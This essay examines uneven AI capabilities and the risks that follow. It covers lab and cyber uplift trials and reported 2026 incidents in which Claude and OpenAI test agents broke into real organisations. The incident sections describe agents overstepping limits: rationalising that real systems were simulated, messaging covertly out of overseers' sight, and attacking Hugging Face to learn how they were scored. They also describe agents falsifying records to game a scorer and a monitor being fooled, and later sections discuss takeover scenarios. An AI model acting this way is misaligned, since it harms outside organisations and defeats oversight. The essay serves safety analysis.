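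When a harm requires several tasks, the chances of success multiply, so the weakest task limits overall success most. Only 12 of the 77 people with models (16%) completed the DNA task, compared with 69% for growing cells. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, 11% would manage both, and fewer would also complete the third. On the same assumption, doubling the success rate at the weakest task would double the proportion who finish everything, while a perfect success rate at growing cells would raise it by less than half.

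The expert comparisons and the laboratory trial can therefore both be right. The UK AI Security Institute's test questions already state the problem, so the model only has to answer. A novice must notice that something is wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and then do the work. How much a model helps also depends on the comparison group, because a model can answer questions better than a specialist and still add little for someone who can watch a good video of the same procedure.

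Evidence is mixed on whether using a model more helps people do laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute says that novices in its internal studies have completed difficult laboratory tasks using a model, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much participants used a model and whether they succeeded at growing cells. Keen participants may both ask more questions and work harder, so neither result isolates the effect of the model.

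### How much more an expert might gain

Current models are still bad at choosing the next experiment, a weakness that an experienced biologist could make up for. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real research decisions and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given one-sentence hints, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

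An expert might know which hint to give when a novice wouldn't, which suggests that people who already know a good deal could gain the most from a model. However, LabBench covers ordinary drug discovery and genomics, and it ran each agent only once per task. It also measures agreement with one laboratory's decisions, and other choices might sometimes have worked as well.

Researchers have much less evidence about experts than about novices. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by a contributor to the laboratory trial, calls for work to begin on trials of experts, which will be considerably harder to design and run. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effects of AI outside them. They could understate the effects because volunteers who lose interest can quit, whereas a determined attacker may persist for years. But they could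 also overstate them, because the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory, which most attackers would lack.

Legitimate research shows how AI and expertise combine. CSIS describes a project from August 2026 in which scientists used specialised AI models to design new viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked, a success rate of about 5%, as in the one-success calculation. One working design would already have been a result for them, but every attempt, including the failures, required expert staff, custom-made DNA and laboratory screening.

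Even a large uplift in laboratory skill wouldn't raise the risk of an outbreak proportionally. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* project, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory trial in which models made novices five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they make sense if laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker needs.

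### AI and flaws in software

Attacks on software come closer to the calculation in which one success among many tries is enough. Each try is quick and costs little money, the attacker can often tell at once whether it worked, and they can test a private copy of the target program without risking detection. They also need fewer physical resources.

A complete attack still has several stages, however, which held novices back until recently. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants worked on security challenges, half of them with AI tools, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

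Few of the differences were statistically significant. On the easiest of three complete attacks, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and five points among people with technical experience. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. The models helped novices most with the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as help in getting started, through basic skills or motivation, rather than a boost at every stage.

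Safeguards also hindered the people with AI. Half of them had a model refuse a question, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured what people could do with 2025 models that had safeguards, and its results are weaker evidence about current models or models with their safeguards removed.

Finding a software flaw is a narrower skill than carrying out an attack, and AI has already changed how many flaws are found. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by 13 November. By another count, there were 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

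Attackers use few of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4% and says it has stayed steady. In October, Microsoft published 1,415 security advisories, compared with about 100 a month before June, and attackers had exploited one of the flaws (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered, and one of its researchers said AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

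If the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4%, the number exploited still grows with the total, from about 670 of 48,150 flaws to about 1,400 of 100,222. Other counts differ on the size of the increase. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's security researchers found exploitation had also grown by almost 100%. Researchers at Cisco Talos, the security unit of the networking company Cisco, found that additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed to have been used in attacks rose by 37%, while published flaws rose by 105%.

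The low share shows that discovering a flaw and using it are separate steps, and that most discoveries so far have not led to known attacks. But none of these figures measures how well models can attack. A flaw usually enters the public count because someone reported it to get it fixed, and a criminal who finds one with a model has good reason to keep it secret. Attackers may also take time to exploit a flaw that became public only last month.

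The one-success calculation works in reverse for defenders. Suppose an organisation has 100 serious flaws in its systems and a 95% chance of repairing each one in time. The chance that it repairs all of them in time is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If attackers exploit a random 1.4% of flaws, the chance that at least one of those is still open is about 7%. But attackers prefer flaws in widely used software, which is why Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to prioritise repairs based on known attacks, exposed systems and the damage a break-in would do.

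## Accidents caused by high skill and poor judgement

A model's weaknesses tend to hinder anyone using it to plan an attack. But nobody intends an accident, so safety depends partly on the model noticing that something is wrong and stopping. If it is bad at this, it is more dangerous, just as a car is more dangerous with weak brakes.

Claude's poor judgement in Project Vend did little damage because Claude was only running a small shop. Suppose a later model makes half as many serious errors of judgement, but its greater skill and access make each one ten times as damaging. The expected damage would be five times as high, even though the model's judgement has improved.

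Morris and colleagues call this combination the "Golem Problem". In Jewish folklore, a golem is a clay figure that its maker brings to life as a servant, strong and obedient but with no sense of what its orders are for. The AI version has superhuman skill in a field such as programming but little awareness of its situation, so it might pursue a narrow objective without foreseeing the consequences. Morris and colleagues described this as a possibility in January 2026, and by the end of that summer several AI companies had reported accidents that resemble it.

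### Claude and the simulation that was real

Developers often test a model's hacking skill with a capture-the-flag exercise. The model gets a fictional scenario and a target computer, and must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". As in other tests of dangerous abilities, developers turn off the safeguards that stop released models from helping with attacks.

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during these evaluations. The company found a fourth case in August. In a fuller assessment in September, it said that all four evaluations came from the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

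| Model | What it managed to do | Where its judgement failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library and entered a security company's live database | Explained away repeated signs that it was on the real internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered a real company's systems, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Knew the company was real, but assumed it was a permitted target because it shared a name with the fictional one |
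| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts that had nothing to do with the exercise | Checked whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Attacked them after failing to abort its task |

At first Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures, and TechSpot quotes it as admitting a "failure of operational security". Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning, and Anthropic assumed Claude believed this. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It now blames the models' biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and their recklessness, meaning that they are willing to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

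Mythos 5 shows both faults most clearly. When it ran into the software library's defences against automated sign-ups, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it reasoned that publishing the package on the real site would be an attack and not okay, then concluded that the site was probably simulated. It then looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which an exercise would be unlikely to require. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. The library removed the package within an hour.

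Mythos 5 was able to recognise that the evidence came from real systems. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they classified 79% of the pieces as real. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real only 1% of the time. Psychologists would call this a gap between competence and performance. A test of whether Mythos 5 can tell a real website from a fake one would have been reassuring.

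Anthropic also reran the episode from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. When Anthropic added stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, much as before. It gave up on publishing the package on the real site only when a message stated outright that the site was on the public internet.

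Instructions about which systems were off limits worked better, but their effect wore off quickly. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when such an instruction was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity influences it more than what it has read.

People made mistakes too. Someone left the connection open, and nobody had told Claude which systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic's tests before release had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no permitted solution. The company believes proper isolation would have prevented all four break-ins.

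That is probably right about those four, but isolation isn't always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions on the live internet there. Most useful agents need some such access, so their developers have to rely partly on the model's own restraint.

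### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI's case involved far more agents and much less confusion about what was real. On 7 July the company began a test in which tens of thousands of agents, each working alone, had to exploit specified flaws in software. By 13 July about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack to tasks that nobody could solve. In some of the programs, the specified flaw could not give an attacker what the task demanded. The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40% of the tasks had this problem. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the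 tasks that agents discussed with one another.

The agents were not supposed to communicate with one another. While looking for ways to cheat, some noticed that they all used the same internal service for installing software and could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They appointed coordinators, divided up the work and gave one another the right to veto risky steps. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from what happened to them.

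Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers without solving the tasks. They didn't submit them, because they believed a checker would read the record of their work and disqualify any answer obtained the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. But OpenAI had never set up such a checker, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

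That was a factual mistake. More seriously, many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. One of them reasoned, "Task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative, but the break-in continued. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did.

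OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an earlier run of the same test. Staff traced the activity to agents using the service as a message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July, agents overloaded the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weakness the agents had exploited and resumed testing two days later. Its leaders in charge of security incidents had not understood why the message board mattered. The company did not notice suspicious activity again until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

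Some of the human error came earlier, in training. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, on a website that offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself control of the computer, changed the time and received its reward. In one of the training runs behind the main model, this kind of trespassing became more common as training went on.

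Other companies have had similar accidents. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

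### Warning shot or negligent experiment

Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) presents the attack as a sign of what hospitals, banks and public utilities could face as more capable systems become available. In its own report, OpenAI argues that organisations can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, and it expects criminals to start using groups of agents deliberately.

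The evidence supports this reading's emphasis on the agents' skill. They found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack on a real company without human direction. But this reading draws attention to future criminals and away from the company whose own test got out of control. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, observes that this framing also makes the breach a "product demo", because a warning about a model's power also advertises the model. Lawfare does not suggest that OpenAI staged the attack.

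In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the people who ran the test. Millions of programmers use agents every day with few problems, he argues, but OpenAI removed the restrictions and released a large number of agents with poor containment. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one wins a navigation contest. He expects more accidents of this sort, which he describes as "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

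Newport's account explains the ignored alarm and the quick restart, which people who call the incident a warning shot tend to overlook. OpenAI's follow-up experiments also support his distinction between tests and ordinary use. When the company ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that its customers get, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of up to 100 or more.

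He says less about why the agents behaved as they did. Negligence explains how they were able to get out, but not why they did, and many of them knew they weren't supposed to. His forecast that the harm will stay limited rests mostly on a separate argument, that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are nowhere near building a system too capable for people to control. The attack on Hugging Face neither confirms nor refutes that argument.

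A very large accident might not require such a system. The agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it held information about their test. If they had expected to find that information on a hospital's network, the same skill and reasoning might have led them there, and patients could have suffered. But these incidents came nowhere near mass casualties. The known damage is stolen data, deleted records and the work of cleaning up. The incidents show that capable agents can get into real systems without anyone intending it. How much harm follows depends on what those systems control and how quickly somebody notices the intrusion.

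### Poor understanding or the wrong priorities

A system can cause an accident because it misunderstands its situation, or because it understands well enough but prioritises the wrong things. Researchers call the second problem misalignment, meaning that a system pursues something other than what its developers want. One way to tell the two apart is to correct any misunderstanding and see whether the behaviour changes.

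Claude Opus 4.7 looks more like a case of misunderstanding. It hardly ever questioned whether it had permission to attack the company, but it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission. The internal research model is harder to classify. It stopped its attack as soon as it realised the systems were real, as a system that was only mistaken would, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on.

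Better evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote far more than how it acted. The model was also about twice as likely to admit that it might be causing real harm when the researchers said that its operators would not read the answer (27% versus 13%). The effect is modest and could have several causes, but we would not expect it if the model were simply confused. OpenAI's agents are the clearest example of wrong priorities, because many of them said the attack was off limits before joining it.

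None of this shows that the models had secret ambitions. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had a goal beyond finishing the exercise or tried to hide what it had done. OpenAI's agents did falsify parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, but they were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely showed interest in deceiving people. The investigators caution that they could have missed subtler cases, and they did not examine whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

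Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others, so chasing a high score doesn't explain everything either. OpenAI believes that its models began to use improvised channels because they had learned in training that working together through an official one helped. That could help explain why the agents cooperated, but not why some made that sacrifice.

The comparison with a golem therefore fits these cases only partly. A golem does damage because it doesn't understand, so more common sense would prevent the damage. Mythos 5 could recognise a real website, and OpenAI's agents recognised the limits of their task, but recognising a problem didn't reliably make them stop. Making a model more capable won't necessarily fix this, and may make it better at finding reasons to continue.

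Training can apparently help. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so nobody knows how they would behave on the real internet. Even a much lower rate would matter for a model used by millions of people, although few of them would put it in such a situation.

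### Trusting an impressive system with ordinary work

Some accidents develop slowly, as people give a system work that it does unreliably and its mistakes pass into things that others depend on. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a model's most impressive skills may overestimate its weakest ones. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The experiments on how people generalise from a model's answers give some reason to expect this.

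A more accurate model can lead to more uncaught errors if people check its work less carefully. Suppose a model gets 10% of cases wrong and a reviewer catches nine out of ten of its mistakes, so 1% of all cases go out with an error. A new version gets only 2% wrong, but the reviewer, who now rarely finds anything, pays less attention and catches one mistake in five. Now 1.6% of cases go out with an error, up from 1%.

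In one fictional scenario, accidents of this kind lead to a catastrophe even though AI never becomes as capable as human experts. It begins when a company replaces nearly all its architects with a chatbot. The buildings look good in pictures, but one has a basement in the wrong place and ventilation that doesn't suit the climate. The developer still makes a profit because the design cost so little, while the tenants live with mould. AI replaces experts in other professions too, until few people are left who could spot the mistakes. Finally, a government connects an AI system to its nuclear launch system after more than a million hours of successful simulations, and the AI mistakes a cluster of balloons for incoming missiles.

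The writer considers the story very unlikely. It requires companies and governments to ignore visible failures for years, and many people would have reasons to object. Its individual steps are more believable. The person who chooses the system may not be the one its errors harm, so bad results don't always lead to a correction. Simulations can also miss the rare situation that matters, just as random test boards missed the easy puzzles that defeated Bhatia's model.

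The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack provides a small real example. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They handed much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of data. The investigators didn't notice some of these errors for some time, and they expect others remain.

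The agents' summaries could also mislead even when they contained no plain error. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The agent that summarised this did not make clear that it was deceptive. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

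These specialists in the failings of AI knew that their assistants were unreliable, but relied on them because people could not have read everything in the time available. So telling users about a model's weaknesses, as Morris and colleagues recommend, would not have helped much. The errors caused no known harm, and the inquiry would not have been possible in that time without AI. But an organisation that uses AI to produce more material than its staff can read will face the same choice, perhaps in a setting where an undetected error kills people.

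Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched for its own incidents. It used AI agents for the first search in July because there were so many transcripts, and the agents missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth break-in. The company later tested whether its automated monitors would have caught the three break-ins it had studied in depth. The monitors that can block an action as it happens did so reliably. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 case. It accepted Mythos 5's claim that its surroundings were simulated because the model had repeated the claim so often.

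## Whether an error-prone AI could take control, and how long the errors will last

As far as investigators could tell, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get information about a test, not power. Taking control from humanity, the most extreme form of loss of control, would be a far larger undertaking. An AI system would have to gain command of money, computers, factories or weapons, and keep it while people tried to take it back. Silly mistakes, such as selling metal cubes at a loss, seem to make this the least believable of AI's dangers.

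### Why mistakes might stop a takeover

The pseudonymous writer titotal, a computational physicist, builds an argument on this in *The bullseye framework*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new. Every person has mental flaws and every complex program has bugs, so titotal argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a person can, will have flaws too, unless somebody can give a very good reason why it should be the exception.

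Developers will fix the flaws that harm the work they built the system for, but will probably miss many of the others. Bobby Fischer, the chess champion, believed wild conspiracy theories that didn't hurt his chess. An AI that ran a factory superbly could have equally strange ideas about how governments respond to threats, and nobody would correct them because they would never affect the factory. The AI could try to correct itself, but it would be using the same faulty reasoning.

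A plan for world domination would also include steps that an AI couldn't work out by thinking alone. Physicists can't exactly solve the equation that governs atoms for more than a very few of them, because the calculation would need more memory than there are atoms in the universe, so they use approximations and check them by experiment. In one well-known takeover story, an AI has someone mix proteins in a beaker and gets a factory for microscopic machines. According to titotal, the AI would need a lot of trial and error first. Each trial would take time, might fail through bad luck and would give people a chance to notice.

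For these reasons titotal expects early attempts at takeover to fail, and calls such failures "warning shots". People would learn what the system had tried, watch for it and spend more on safety. Some systems would strike too early because a newer AI with different goals could overtake them if they waited to become stronger. *Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World?* (2023) considers how selection effects would shape the first serious attempt. If many systems were weighing their chances of success, the first to act could well be one that had overestimated its own.

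The hope is that a takeover becomes harder faster than AI becomes more capable. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success. If people respond so well that the chance halves after each failure, the probability that any attempt succeeds is about 2%, however many there are. If AI instead improves so quickly that the chance doubles after each failure, the probability that one of the first seven attempts succeeds is 82%.

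### Whether one great skill would be enough

The argument assumes that a takeover needs many different skills. If superhuman hacking or persuasion were enough, a system could take control despite being very bad at everything else. Nobody has a tested list of the abilities required, so testers might be reassured by a weakness that doesn't matter, or fail to measure one that would stop a takeover attempt.

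One skill probably wouldn't be enough to take control, since control of a computer network doesn't bring control of an army. But a system that was very good at breaking into computers could steal money and hire people to do whatever it did badly. The agent that ran a shop in San Francisco hired staff in its first two weeks. People working for a hostile AI, perhaps without knowing who their employer was, would make up for its weaknesses much as a human partner does in deliberate misuse. But any of them might become suspicious and call the police.

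Many of the best-known failures matter no more for a takeover than for hacking. One reader of *The bullseye framework* replied to titotal that developers will deliberately train AI in the skills that do matter, such as strategic planning, cybersecurity, getting people to cooperate and running large organisations. Customers will pay for these skills. If so, developers will remove the relevant flaws in the course of ordinary business.

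A second reader answered that no human is close to the best at all of those things, and expected AI systems to specialise too. In the essay, titotal makes a similar point about triathlon winners, who seldom hold the titles in swimming, cycling or running. A relay team of three specialists would easily beat the best triathlete. By analogy, titotal expects the best AI to be many specialised systems under a manager that need not be very clever, and that people could replace if it rebelled.

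Since then, the same few general models have led on most benchmarks, so specialisation has been weaker than the analogy suggests. A general model can also use a specialist program when it needs one, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did when it won a chess tournament by running Stockfish. Who could replace the manager is still a good question, but it is now about human oversight rather than the AI's mistakes.

### Patience, and what people do with a warning

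An AI that has never done a backflip will not manage one on its first try in a robot body, however many manuals it has read. Critics of titotal's argument accept this, but reply that a sensible AI would know it too, and would choose a plan without backflips or find an innocent-seeming reason to practise.

The Hugging Face attack offers some evidence on both sides. The agents let one another veto risky steps, but their whole effort depended on their false belief that a checker existed. A takeover would also depend on many beliefs, about guards, alarms and other people's intentions. An AI could be careful about its known weaknesses and still be wrong about something it had never questioned.

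Another reply is that a premature attack by an AI should hardly change how worried anyone is. Suppose an AI attacks with only a 10% chance of success because it expects stronger rivals soon. If those rivals would also be hostile, humanity has little time to use the warning, and if they would be friendly, the danger was about to pass anyway. But an error-prone AI could be mistaken about its rivals, and then people might have years to act on what they had learned.

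The claim that they would act is the weakest part of titotal's case. The essay predicts an enormous public outcry after even one deliberate killing by a rebellious AI, which seems right. But smaller warnings, like the monitoring alarm that OpenAI's staff set aside before the Hugging Face attack, are easier to explain away.

An AI's mistakes will prevent a takeover only if four conditions all hold. The attempt must require a skill that the AI lacks and can't get from people or other programs. The AI must fail to recognize this gap in time, its failure must be visible, and people must respond faster than developers improve the next system. If one of these conditions doesn't hold, a takeover still isn't necessarily likely, because the AI would also need goals that led it to try.

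### What several years of human-level AI would change

Some people who warn about superintelligence, AI far better than any human at nearly everything, have written that once AI can do a task at all, it very soon becomes far better at it than people. If so, the world would go from harmless systems to unbeatable ones with little in between. Others who share much of the worry disagree. Chess programs reached a human standard in the mid-1960s and took about 40 years to become far better than any person. In Go, the same step took roughly eight years.

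The length of the interval depends on the chosen starting point. Go programs took years to go from weak to professional play, then only months to go from beating some good players to beating everyone. The starting point is even less clear for a general system, because a model with uneven abilities may surpass humans at programming several years before it surpasses them at managing people.

If AI did spend some years near human level, everyone would see that it mattered before superintelligence arrived. Researchers could study real systems to find out when they turn against their operators. They could also use these systems to speed up safety research and to guard stronger systems that nobody yet trusts. One proponent of this view thinks a three-year interval makes takeover about three times less likely, though that is a personal judgement. Human-level systems would also bring dangers of their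 own.

The main objection is that practice on weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones, because a safeguard that has worked only against AIs too weak to take control hasn't been tested against one that could. Several years of experience would still help, especially with human mistakes such as leaving a test connected to the internet. But the safeguards would have to work the first time they are used on an AI that could take control.

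The ability to help people guard against AI may also arrive early or late. Toner argues that unevenness makes this matter more for anyone who hopes to use AI in safety research or in defence against biological and computer attacks. These uses could wait for better models if all abilities improved together, but otherwise people need to develop them now so that they become some of AI's strengths. Many models are poor at spotting bad reasoning behind a right answer, which shows that this won't happen automatically.

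### How much the newest models have improved

Two pairs of models in Humanity's First Exam show how quickly elementary mistakes are disappearing. All four came out after the question-writers finished in late July 2026, so each improvement took a few months at most. The table gives the percentage of question families in which Kelly and colleagues found all 16 answers correct.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
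|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 49.7% | 73.7% | 83.4% | 92.4% |
| Mathematics and symbols | 70.8% | 83.3% | 92.5% | 98.3% |
| Reasoning and language | 81.5% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Space and position | 33.4% | 74.3% | 84.0% | 90.1% |
| Vision | 30.5% | 62.4% | 73.9% | 90.2% |

The overall failure rate roughly halved in both pairs, as did the gap between mathematics and vision, which fell from 40 to 21 points for Claude and from 19 to 8 for GPT. Models have been weakest at looking at pictures, but in these results that weakness is shrinking fast.

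The gap between mathematics and vision scores narrowed partly because mathematics scores were already high and had less room to rise. Claude eliminated about the same share of its remaining failures in both subjects, while GPT eliminated a larger share in mathematics. An elementary test also can't measure progress on hard problems, so it shows that the models' weakest abilities are improving but not whether their strongest are improving faster.

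The improvement also depends on the settings. With reasoning effort set low, GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score falls to about 73%, below the older GPT-6 Astra's roughly 81%. A user who wants quick, cheap answers could find the newer model less reliable. The way the team filtered the questions probably also makes the newer models look slightly better than they are, since they are further removed from the models used for the filtering.

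Some well-known failures have disappeared. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Anyone who took the bad arithmetic for a permanent limit would have been proved wrong within about three years.

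Other failures have lasted, including the miscounted mugs and the textbook answers to altered riddles. Scores in the reasoning and language category, which includes questions about events that never happened, hardly improved in either pair. But the category has only 18 families of questions, so each family is worth almost six points.

### Why AI might stay uneven

Toner expects weaknesses to persist even as AI improves, and gives four reasons. One is that programs can check some kinds of work, as verifiable rewards require, but not others. Toner's example is planning a child's summer. A parent has to compare day camps with sleepaway camps, read reviews, and find out where the child's friends are going. None of this is intellectually hard, but it would be hard to write a program that scores the plan.

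The next reason is missing context, as the example of the grants manager at Georgetown illustrates. Toner adds that a developer who built a system for that job would probably have to start again for the next organisation.

Opponents are another source of unevenness. Scientists using AI can assume that nobody is trying to make it fail. A company whose agent reads email from strangers has to consider that a message might contain hidden instructions that hijack the agent. Armed forces have the hardest case because their enemies have strong reason to deceive the system.

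Toner's last reason is that more jobs depend on the physical world than it may seem. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts in a machine shop, finds that they don't quite work and builds others. An experienced colleague could advise him by video call, which would make the advice a "cognitive" task by the usual definition, but the advice would draw on decades of work by hand. Some laboratories are easier to automate. In parts of materials science, machines can already mix a compound and measure its properties without help.

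All four reasons apply especially strongly to a takeover. An AI could not rehearse one and check the result, much of the necessary information would be in people's heads, everyone who found out would become an opponent, and the plan would eventually have to affect physical things. This makes Toner's account the best available support for titotal's premise that the relevant weaknesses will last. Hacking is a large exception because the opponent is a computer system and a program can check success immediately.

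In the talk, Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and doesn't claim that the gaps are permanent. Toner compares the process to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature will end up even, but first the fluid forms swirls that stay hot or cold for a long time. The effects on people living through the change depend on which abilities come first and how far apart they arrive.

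### AI that repairs its own gaps

The opposing view is that these errors will last only until AI can do AI research. Automated researchers would then look for whatever prevents AI from learning other skills and fix it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, argues this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. After that, he expects limitations to "melt away relatively quickly", including models' need for large amounts of data.

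Better learning would address some of Toner's reasons more easily than others. An AI that learned from a few examples, as a new employee does, could pick up the grants manager's job by doing it. It would also need less feedback, so tasks that are slow to check would hold it back less. But opponents would still adapt, and a chemist's experiments would still take as long as the reactions do. The gaps in physical tasks would probably be the last to close.

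For this to happen, today's uneven models have to be good enough at AI research. Patel argues that they nearly are, because AI research suits their strengths better than mathematics does. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that AI has become good at proving things but has shown very little sign of asking deep new questions. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Mathematicians value new concepts more than settling many conjectures, but an AI company will accept any change that makes training cheaper or models better, even if no one understands why it works.

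Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already seen the value of its main component. Current models are best at connecting existing ideas and trying them persistently. The example may make the task look easier than it was, because we now know which ideas were worth connecting.

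There is also direct evidence that AI is speeding up the work. Patel cites METR, which concluded after three months inside Anthropic that progress there on well-defined tasks is twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. But research also includes choosing what to test, and METR's results on designing evaluations suggest that models are still much weaker at that than at running the test.

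AI remains uneven even in mathematics. Before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem, the mathematician Daniel Litt discussed this unevenness in an interview titled *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. If Ord is right about new questions, that forecast still holds after the breakthroughs, though AI has progressed far more than a reader might have guessed from the title.

### How much warning each forecast allows

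Patel, who hosts many leading AI researchers on his podcast, shortened his forecast for superintelligence in the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

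He still thinks the weaknesses are real. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, and he continues to reject the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. He predicts that AI can become excellent at AI research first and acquire the missing abilities afterwards.

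Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 20% chance that such an explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. In Patel's debate between the two, most of the difference comes from how far they expect AI to improve itself with a fixed supply of computers and data. Better AI might find ways to use that supply more efficiently, which would produce still better AI, and so on. Kokotajlo expects large gains from this loop. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too weak, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

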